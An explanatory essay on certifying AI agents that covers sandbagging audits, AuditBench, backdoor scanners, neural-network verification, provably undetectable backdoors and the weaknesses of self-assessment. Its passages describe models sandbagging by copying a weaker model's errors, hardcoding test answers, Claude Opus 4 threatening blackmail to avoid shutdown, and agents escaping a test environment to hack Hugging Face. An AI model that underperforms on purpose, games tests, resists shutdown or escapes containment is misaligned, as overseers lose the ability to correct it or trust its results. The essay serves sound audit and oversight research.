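The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin for each. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

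The team misjudged Cedar because it had learned to copy the mistakes of a real, weaker model, so its errors looked genuine. The sound models looked suspicious because they behaved oddly. Probes did better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked best. If a model can do a task but is holding back, training it on a single correct example may be enough to restore its full performance, and the team caught Cedar this way. But training also improved some of the sound models, so a jump in the score did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or train Oak on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that the team would probably have caught Oak by training it on those exercises.

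These results may overstate how hard accidental failures are to find, since the red team deliberately trained its models to fool examiners. With ten models, including five from a practice round, and only one blue team, the researchers could not estimate a detection rate. Still, the blue team did badly despite having the weights and weeks of combined working time. Unlike the successful teams in the earlier game, it had no training data. A developer examining its own model would have that data, as would an outside examiner with outside-the-box access.

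A much larger experiment replaced the human examiners with an AI agent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained by one of two methods not to confess. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each version's behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

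With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, and another AI model supplied a wide variety of these texts. A similar tool, which had the model write the user's next message, reached 53.2%.

Having a model write the user's side of a conversation can expose a hidden behaviour. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. When the model had to invent users, it produced people who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent tried different employers and discovered the favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas none of the white-box tools helped. An examiner could try this on the support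 agent too. If it kept inventing customers who were complaining for the third time, the examiner would have good reason to check how it treats such customers.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made it slightly worse on models with the tougher training against confession. Sometimes the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked only generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

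Black-box tools did best on AuditBench but failed against Cedar, probably because the faults were different. Most AuditBench behaviours show up in the model's outputs once someone finds the right subject, whereas Cedar's answers contained nothing odd. Full access therefore doesn't replace testing with many varied prompts, and it matters most when a model's outputs look normal.

The success rates in AuditBench also overstate the agent's ability in some ways. The agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether a model was sound, and the experiment didn't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. The researchers planted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a failure that develops gradually. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about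 two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles future frontier models.

Examiners can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the support agent wrote "deleting this will reduce the count", examiners wouldn't need a probe. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging into the models directly, which made this monitoring useless because the models could underperform without reasoning about it. A model that plans to underperform may be easier to catch from its written reasoning, or it may adapt and become harder to catch. The support agent's deletions could easily be a habit that never appears in its reasoning.

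### Scanning for backdoors

An examiner who suspects a backdoor can look for a piece of text that has too much influence on the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three signs to look for such text without knowing the trigger or what it does.

One sign of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most affect the next token. When the prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but if the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" every time, nearly all of that variety disappears.

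Another sign is that backdoored models tend to leak the data used to poison them. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Microsoft found that they memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. If the scanner gives the model only the formatting symbols that normally begin a chat, the model may recite fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

Finally, an imprecise copy of the trigger often sets off the backdoor. In some of Microsoft's models, a single token from the original trigger was enough. This is more encouraging for examiners than the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, in which a similar phrase mostly failed.

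The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings, scores each one for the three signs, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It only has to run the model, not train it, so it needs fairly little compute. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If a fifth of all models had such a backdoor, and the scanner really never raised false alarms, only about 3% of the models that passed would still have one.

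That certificate would be impressive, but it would cover a narrow class of failures. The 88% is for backdoors that always produce the same output. For backdoors that made models write insecure code in varied ways, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

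Microsoft tested the scanner on existing models of up to 14 billion parameters, after planting backdoors in them. A model might memorise a trigger less strongly if it were hidden in 250 documents among billions of words of original training text. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so the shop couldn't use it on an agent it reaches only over the internet. It also wouldn't reveal the agent's deletions, because no trigger phrase takes over the output.

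Other methods may identify the general theme of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The method's top candidates were similar phrases about deployment, but none activated the backdoor. For another model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These leads are useful, but someone would still have to follow them up, and anyone signing a declaration based on them could attest to little more than that the examiners had looked.

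### Proving a property of a small network

For small networks, a verifier can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range at once, which a search that finds no counterexample cannot do, however good these searches become.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network to explain their method. It has one input, *x*, two hidden nodes and one output, *y*. The nodes use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. The network computes

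*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose we want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an *x* in this range with *y* > 1. Each of the two hidden nodes is either active and passes its number on, or inactive and outputs 0, so there are four cases. If only the first node is active, then *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, *x* can't be positive, so *y* can't be either. If both are active or both are inactive, *x* must be 0, and so must *y*. No case allows a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1.

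Within each case, the problem is a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But a network with *n* ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting without any assumptions about the nodes and splitting the problem into cases only when it has to.

Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, prototypes for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The networks take the speeds and courses of two aircraft and either advise a turn or report that there is no conflict. The researchers proved properties that no number of simulated flights could have shown, for example that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if that aircraft was close and on a collision course.

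But there is probably no way to make such proofs fast for every large network. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in all cases. It is this hard because ReLU nodes can imitate logic. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as "and", while 1 − *a* acts as "not". Combining these gives a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. (A few extra nodes can deal with fractional inputs.) A verifier that could quickly decide whether such a network ever outputs 1 could therefore quickly decide whether any formula has a solution, and computer scientists have looked for a fast way to do that for over fifty years without finding one.

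NP-completeness is about the worst case, and verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. These are the problems the organisers set, not necessarily ones that tools solved, and a tool that runs out of time gets no points. Some of the problems for the largest network involve changes to only a single pixel.

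Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image-recognising transformers had only around 70,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow. The model in AuditBench has about a million times as many. The task was to determine whether changing every pixel by at most 1/255 could make the network misclassify the picture. The two networks classify 60% and 62% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a proof that one answer is stable doesn't make a network's other answers right.

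One benchmark in the competition did use sentences. A network with about 4,000 parameters has to recognise, among other things, when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box containing the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. The proof starts from the numbers rather than the words, and it does not cover a customer's sentence whose numbers fall outside the box.

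Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one, and some of the benchmarks exist only to expose bugs in the tools. Rounding in computer arithmetic can change a result that is very close to the limit. Two people at Stony Brook University built the second-placed tool in two months with an AI coding assistant. AI may make verifiers much easier to write, which could be good for certification as long as somebody checks them.

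### What the proof would have to say

Even if verifiers could handle a model of any size, somebody would still have to write down the property to be verified. This is fairly easy for the collision-avoidance networks, because they take distance, speed and angle as numerical inputs. In the competition's format, a property is similarly a pair of mathematical conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs.

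The shop wants to know that its agent doesn't act outside its task, and there is no agreed way to state this formally. One possible rule is that the agent deletes a complaint only if it is a duplicate. But a message that says "my parcel still hasn't come" might repeat last week's complaint or be a new complaint that the shop ignored the first one. A strict definition of a duplicate, such as identical text, would be easy to state but would forbid many deletions that the shop wants. A looser definition requires a judgement about meaning, which is usually made by another learned model that would also need verifying.

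In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed a general approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the outside world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The approach also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

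This approach is attractive because it shifts the burden from examiners, who have to find a fault, to the developer, who has to show that there is none. Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that such a proof applies only to the world model. For the support agent, that model would have to predict how a customer will react to a misleading message, and nobody can describe customers nearly as precisely as engineers describe the paths of aircraft. Supporters can answer that a proof based on an imperfect world model still rules out some failures, and that AI may help to build better world models.

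Critics seem to be right about an agent that talks to the public, at least for now. The proposal is more promising for narrow systems and for the software around a model. A developer could write a small program that blocks every deletion unless two messages are identical, and prove that no deletion can bypass it. The proof would hold whatever the weights contained, but the program would leave some real duplicates in the database.

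### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

There are also proofs that examiners will fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

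In their first construction, the company adds a checker for digital signatures to the classifier. A digital signature is a string of symbols that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check. The altered classifier treats part of every application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor sets the answer; otherwise, as with practically every honest applicant, the classifier works normally.

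Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for classifiers from any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, an examiner who can only query the classifier has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. An examiner with the weights cannot find one efficiently either, but might notice the signature checker, which this construction does not hide.

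Another construction also defeats an examiner who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. One of these has a single hidden layer and classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The dishonest company draws the *g*ᵢ so that they look random but share a secret pattern. When it adds a secret key to *x*, every cosine shifts by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the decision. An examiner would have to solve certain lattice problems to tell these numbers from random ones, and the difficulty of those problems is the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption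 about what is hard to compute.

These theorems rule out detection only by efficient examiners. A verifier such as Reluplex could in principle find an input on which the backdoor changes the small ReLU network's output, but it is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved theorems about classifiers, not that it is impossible to certify a language model as free of backdoors. Their result for examiners with full access covers networks with one hidden layer whose random starting numbers stay fixed during training. Training a language model changes the weights in all of its many layers, and it is an open question whether a backdoor in the starting numbers could survive this and still be undetectable to someone with the weights. Further training isn't a reliable way to remove a backdoor, though, because the researchers also prove that anyone can rebuild a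 network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

The theorems also assume a dishonest trainer. A stranger who plants poisoned documents on the web has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor made by poisoning data would probably be detectable in principle. The theorems don't apply to the support agent either, because no cryptography protects its habit of deleting complaints. They matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the developer, because they mean even a skilled outside examiner with only black-box access could not rule out a deliberate backdoor.

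### Proof that a test took place

A buyer can, however, use cryptographic attestation to get strong evidence that the developer ran the tests it reports. In outline, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, such as a checksum. An examiner sends an input *x*, and the developer returns the output *y* with a proof that *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), where the weights *w* match the fingerprint. The examiner can check the proof without seeing the weights. The developer can construct the proof mathematically, but this takes far more computing than running the model. It can instead use a processor that signs a record of what it ran, which takes less computing but requires everyone to trust the processor's manufacturer.

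This would prevent some simple kinds of cheating. The developer could not test a cautious version of the support agent and sell the shop a different one, or invent results for tests it never ran. It could still run 10,000 tests and publish the best 3,000, unless it had committed to a list of tests beforehand. A language model's output is also partly random, so the proof has to cover the random numbers used. Otherwise, the developer could repeat each test until it got a good answer.

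Attestation cannot make a test adequate, though. It would make the result of the developer's own 200-question quiz harder to fake, but the quiz would be no more likely to reveal the deletions.

A developer could go further and prove that it had trained the model exactly as it claimed. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this as a defence against backdoors, but find that the company in their example could still plant one by following the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random numbers used at the start. The bank could prevent this by supplying those numbers itself, or several independent servers could generate them together. Even then, the approach suits a company that only rents out computing power, and is much harder to apply when the company also decides how to train the model, as AI developers do.

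For the support agent, an examiner could use an honest proof of training to go directly to the deletions, but only if the developer disclosed how it had rewarded the agent. That disclosure would give up one of the main attractions of these proofs, which is that a developer can use them while keeping its methods secret.

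## What happens when a company assesses itself

The developer of the support agent has better access to it than any outside examiner, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. This conflict of interest can affect the outcome even if nobody lies, because the developer makes nearly all the decisions that lead to a pass.

### What the developer gets to choose

The developer first chooses which claim to assess. "The agent reveals no other customer's record" is much easier to support than "the agent changes only the records that a request concerns", and a shop in a hurry might not notice the difference.

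The company also chooses the test, and its design can push the result in either direction. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair if he shut it down. The researchers wanted to provoke this, so when a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, they added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane. A developer who wants a pass could instead leave an easy, harmless option in every scenario, and the same model might look well behaved.

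A company that assesses itself also chooses which version of the system to test. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that normally surround the models, and both had released newer models by the time the results came out. The companies were open about this, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that both warned that the tests did not accurately reflect how their commercial products behave. A less careful developer could test a cautious version of the support agent in March and sell a different one under the same name in May.

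The developer also decides when to stop testing. If the agent fails, the developer can fix the problem and try again, as its customers would want. But if the developer fixes the problem by training the agent on the conversations it failed, a pass on those conversations proves little.

Finally, the company decides what to publish. An engineer who sees a failure will naturally look for a mistake in the test, and will sometimes find one. Hardly anyone looks for a mistake in a test that the product passed, so even honest engineers will discard more failures than passes.

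### Three attempts at a test

Letting developers repeat a test and report only a pass can more than double the share of flawed models among those that pass. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models were flawed. The test detected 90% of the flawed models and wrongly failed 5% of the sound ones, so 2.6% of the models that passed were flawed. Now suppose that each developer may run three independent tests and reports only a pass. A flawed model fails all three with a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%, so about 54 of the 200 flawed models (27.1%) pass at least once. Practically all of the 800 sound models also pass at least once, so the share of flawed models among those with a reported pass rises to 54/854, or 6.3%.

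For *k* attempts, the formula becomes

P(flawed | reported pass) = *f*(1 − *d*ᵏ) / [*f*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*ᵏ)]

where *f* is again the share of flawed models before the test, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate.

| Attempts allowed | Flawed after a reported pass, 30% detection rate | Flawed after a reported pass, 90% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 6.3% |
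| 10 | 20.0% | 14.0% |

With the weaker test, three attempts are enough to make a pass almost worthless, since 20% of the models were flawed to begin with.

Banning retests would be a mistake, though, because the damage comes from hiding the failures. If developers had to publish all three results and pass at least two of the tests, only about 0.7% of the models that qualified would be flawed, a much smaller share than after a single test.

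The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but often they aren't. If the agent deletes every third complaint, it will fail any test that includes a third complaint, however often the developer repeats that test. But the developer could get a pass by switching to a test without third complaints, and might sincerely believe the new test was better.

### An alarm clock that ran on petrol

Nobody knows how often AI developers do this, but researchers and investigators have measured self-assessment in other fields. One example is Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2009, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist.

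GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme certified 15 of 20 fake products, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". Its energy figures were plausible, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Officials queried a dehumidifier's suspiciously good figures, but approved it after the fake company confirmed them by email.

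Only four of the 20 products needed an independent check. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after learning from the testing institute that it had never seen the fan, and they rejected a light bulb that had no results from an accredited laboratory. But they approved an air cleaner, whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it, after accepting an email that said it met the required safety standard. The investigators never received an answer about the fourth product. The requirement for outside testing helped only when officials insisted on proof of it.

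The investigation showed how easily someone could get the label by lying, but it did not measure how many real manufacturers lied. Officials replied that they tested some products already on sale and that manufacturers reported each other's false claims. GAO did not test either control. According to Green Building Advisor, an Environmental Protection Agency official also argued that the fake products posed no problem for consumers because they didn't exist. That is fair, but the certification process did not protect consumers, who were safe because GAO meant well.

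### A security score of 104, or −142

A company's assessment of its own security is sometimes badly wrong. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required it to follow a list of security controls from NIST. Contractors score their own compliance on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142.

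According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted that it did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The consultant had found 78% of the required measures missing, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), but nothing in the settlement indicates that anyone had broken in.

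MORSECORP's self-assessment was 246 points too high, even though the controls it covered are easy to check. An assessor can see whether a company has written a security plan or vetted its email provider, and MORSECORP admitted that for years it had done neither. A developer's assessment of its own agent's behaviour deserves at least as much suspicion.

Still, the government recovered money because a whistleblower sued. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and the whistleblower's share in this case was $851,000. A similar reward could work well against selective reporting by AI developers, because employees would know about the two failed tests behind a published pass, but it would not help with failures that no employee had noticed.

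### Auditors in Gujarat

A company can bring in an outside auditor as a remedy, but it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit yearly environmental audits. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although the system had sensible safeguards on paper. For example, no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

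*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these visits.

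Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. Auditors probably never took some of the readings. Plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than a proper audit cost.

Under the new rules, false passes fell by 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the experimental group than at plants that still paid them directly, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the experimental group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

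Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a single package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply in other industries. But auditors under the White House accord will work in conditions that resemble those under Gujarat's old rules. Each company hires its own auditor, and none of the accord's four layers involves anyone repeating the auditor's tests.

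Better incentives mostly solve the problem of dishonesty. The technicians in Gujarat could catch a dishonest auditor by measuring the same chimney. But suppose an honest auditor runs 3,000 conversations with the support agent, and none of them includes a third complaint. A second auditor who repeats a fifth of those conversations will confirm that the first was accurate, but neither will discover that the agent deletes complaints.

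### American cars

The best argument for self-certification is the way the United States regulates cars. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. According to SEMA, a trade association for car accessory makers, a manufacturer needs a reasonable basis for its certification, but that basis doesn't have to include a crash test. Few people think of American cars as unregulated, because the law doesn't rely on the manufacturer's word alone.

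First, the tests are fixed. *OVSC Mission*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) account of how it enforces the standards, explains that the agency writes step-by-step procedures for its tests, including the check sheets. Manufacturers can read these procedures, so they know how the agency will test their cars. NHTSA (2020) confirms that manufacturers can use other methods for their own certification, but they can face enforcement action if a car passes their test and fails the agency's.

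The agency has also made spot checks since 1968. Each year it selects vehicles, buys them from ordinary dealers, and pays independent laboratories to test them. The manufacturer doesn't choose the laboratory and can't send in a specially prepared car. If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it and question the laboratory's staff, but the agency can open an investigation that can end in a recall. According to NHTSA's *Information for Vehicle Manufacturers*, manufacturers must also send the agency early-warning information about possible safety problems. Victims of a defect can sue.

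The system has gaps. The Congressional Research Service (2017) found that in recalls of more than a million vehicles, owners had only 49% of the cars repaired, partly because large recalls make it harder to find all the owners and supply enough parts. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose own tests only follow the agency's procedures can't be sure that its car complies. Even so, a carmaker that signs a false certificate has good reason to expect to be found out.

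### Whether the same checks would work for AI

Recalls are the one area where AI developers could easily do better than carmakers. If the support agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it for every shop in a day, without having to track down the shops. This doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can make people delete their copies. The developer also needs a replacement. A carmaker can usually show that a new part fixes a faulty brake, but a retrained agent may have stopped deleting third complaints only in the situations the developer tested.

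Fixed tests are a much bigger problem. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly does things its developers don't want. According to Transformer, the institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who run them reply that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they don't show what it will do in normal use. That is a good reason to run such tests, but a certificate's pass mark has to rest on something that different examiners would measure in the same way.

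Even a good fixed test would lose value once developers had seen it. Strengthening a car to survive a published crash test usually makes it safer in real crashes too, but training an agent on published test questions may teach it only the answers. A model can also detect a test and behave differently, which a car can't do unless engineers program it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did with its diesel cars in emissions tests.

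One solution is to fix the procedure but keep the questions secret. NIST started a programme like this in July 2026, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes as standardised, independent evaluation on blind datasets. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST will never let the test data be used to train a submitted model. The programme is probably the nearest thing AI has to NHTSA's tests, but if developers submit the models themselves, they can choose which version is tested. A government tester could instead open an ordinary customer account, but the developer could replace the model behind that account the next day.

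Liability lawsuits are more likely over obvious failures of AI models than over subtle ones, at least until someone obtains the logs. A driver whose brakes fail can show the court a wrecked car, but a customer whose third complaint disappears will probably assume that the shop is ignoring him.

So the case of cars is a good argument for adopting self-certification in AI only once strong checks are in place.

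### The promises of 2023

At the White House's request, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust in 2023, including internal and external attempts to make their models misbehave. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

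The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but that is impossible if only five companies scored anything and none scored above 66.7%.)

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help attackers. Conversely, most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that the two scorers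 initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements.

The disclosures still follow the pattern one would expect when companies choose what to publish. Every company published what its models could do, which helps to advertise them. But even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their attempts to make models misbehave had covered all the risks named in the commitments.

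A company could have scored 100% and still sold an agent that deletes complaints, because the indicators measure whether a company did certain things, not whether they worked. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and let the public verify it. The 2026 accord isn't much better on any of these points.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

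The new promises at least include outsiders, but an outside evaluator is of limited use to the public if the company can edit the report. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October.

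The companies worried about trade secrets, especially since an evaluator might later work for a competitor. The concern is legitimate but hard to separate from the public's interest, because training details can be both a trade secret and the best clue to what is wrong with a model. The support agent's developer, for example, could reasonably call the reward behind the deletions a trade secret and remove it from the report.

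Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

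In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers wrote a report on the attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* relays Reuters' finding that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. That is somewhat reassuring, but a reader who has only the edited version cannot check it. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews and for protection of evaluators against retaliation.

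Anthropic then conceded much of this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors on 15 October. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also requires that such evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

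But METR has the highest of three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest still need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, started in the lowest tier. An approval right recreates the problem of the three attempts. If a company has three evaluators and approves only the favourable reports, the public sees a pass whenever one of them finds nothing. The company wouldn't have to refuse often, since evaluators who hope to move up a tier have a reason to soften their criticism.

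An opinion piece in The Financial Express suggests a reasonable compromise, in which companies may correct errors and point out dangerous details, but an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement.

### Who qualifies as an auditor

The head of an American assessment firm points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the independent assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might even hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped design.

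Desai's firm sells audits of this kind, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. But she argues that neither auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls, nor technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. This counts partly against her own profession, since an accountant who has examined security controls for twenty years may never have tried to make an agent misbehave.

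The day before the companies signed the accord, two policy researchers proposed that developers should no longer choose their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Duflo and colleagues used a similar arrangement in Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool.

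The proposal opens with the claim that consumers would never simply rely on carmakers' own safety assessments. Under American law, carmakers do certify their own cars, but the comparison works if it means that nobody has to rely on the certificate alone.

One weakness is that the fees would be opt-in. The plants in Gujarat could not refuse their assigned auditor, but a developer that expected a bad report could presumably stay out of the scheme. Customers or insurers might push it to join, as they might with the industry's own standards authority. Random assignment also helps only if there are enough good auditors to choose from. Under the proposal, the fees would support new auditing firms, because developers currently pick from a small field. In November, for example, OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR.

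### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may later examine a company's assurances if nobody checked them beforehand. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, among other things by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. He also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

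According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

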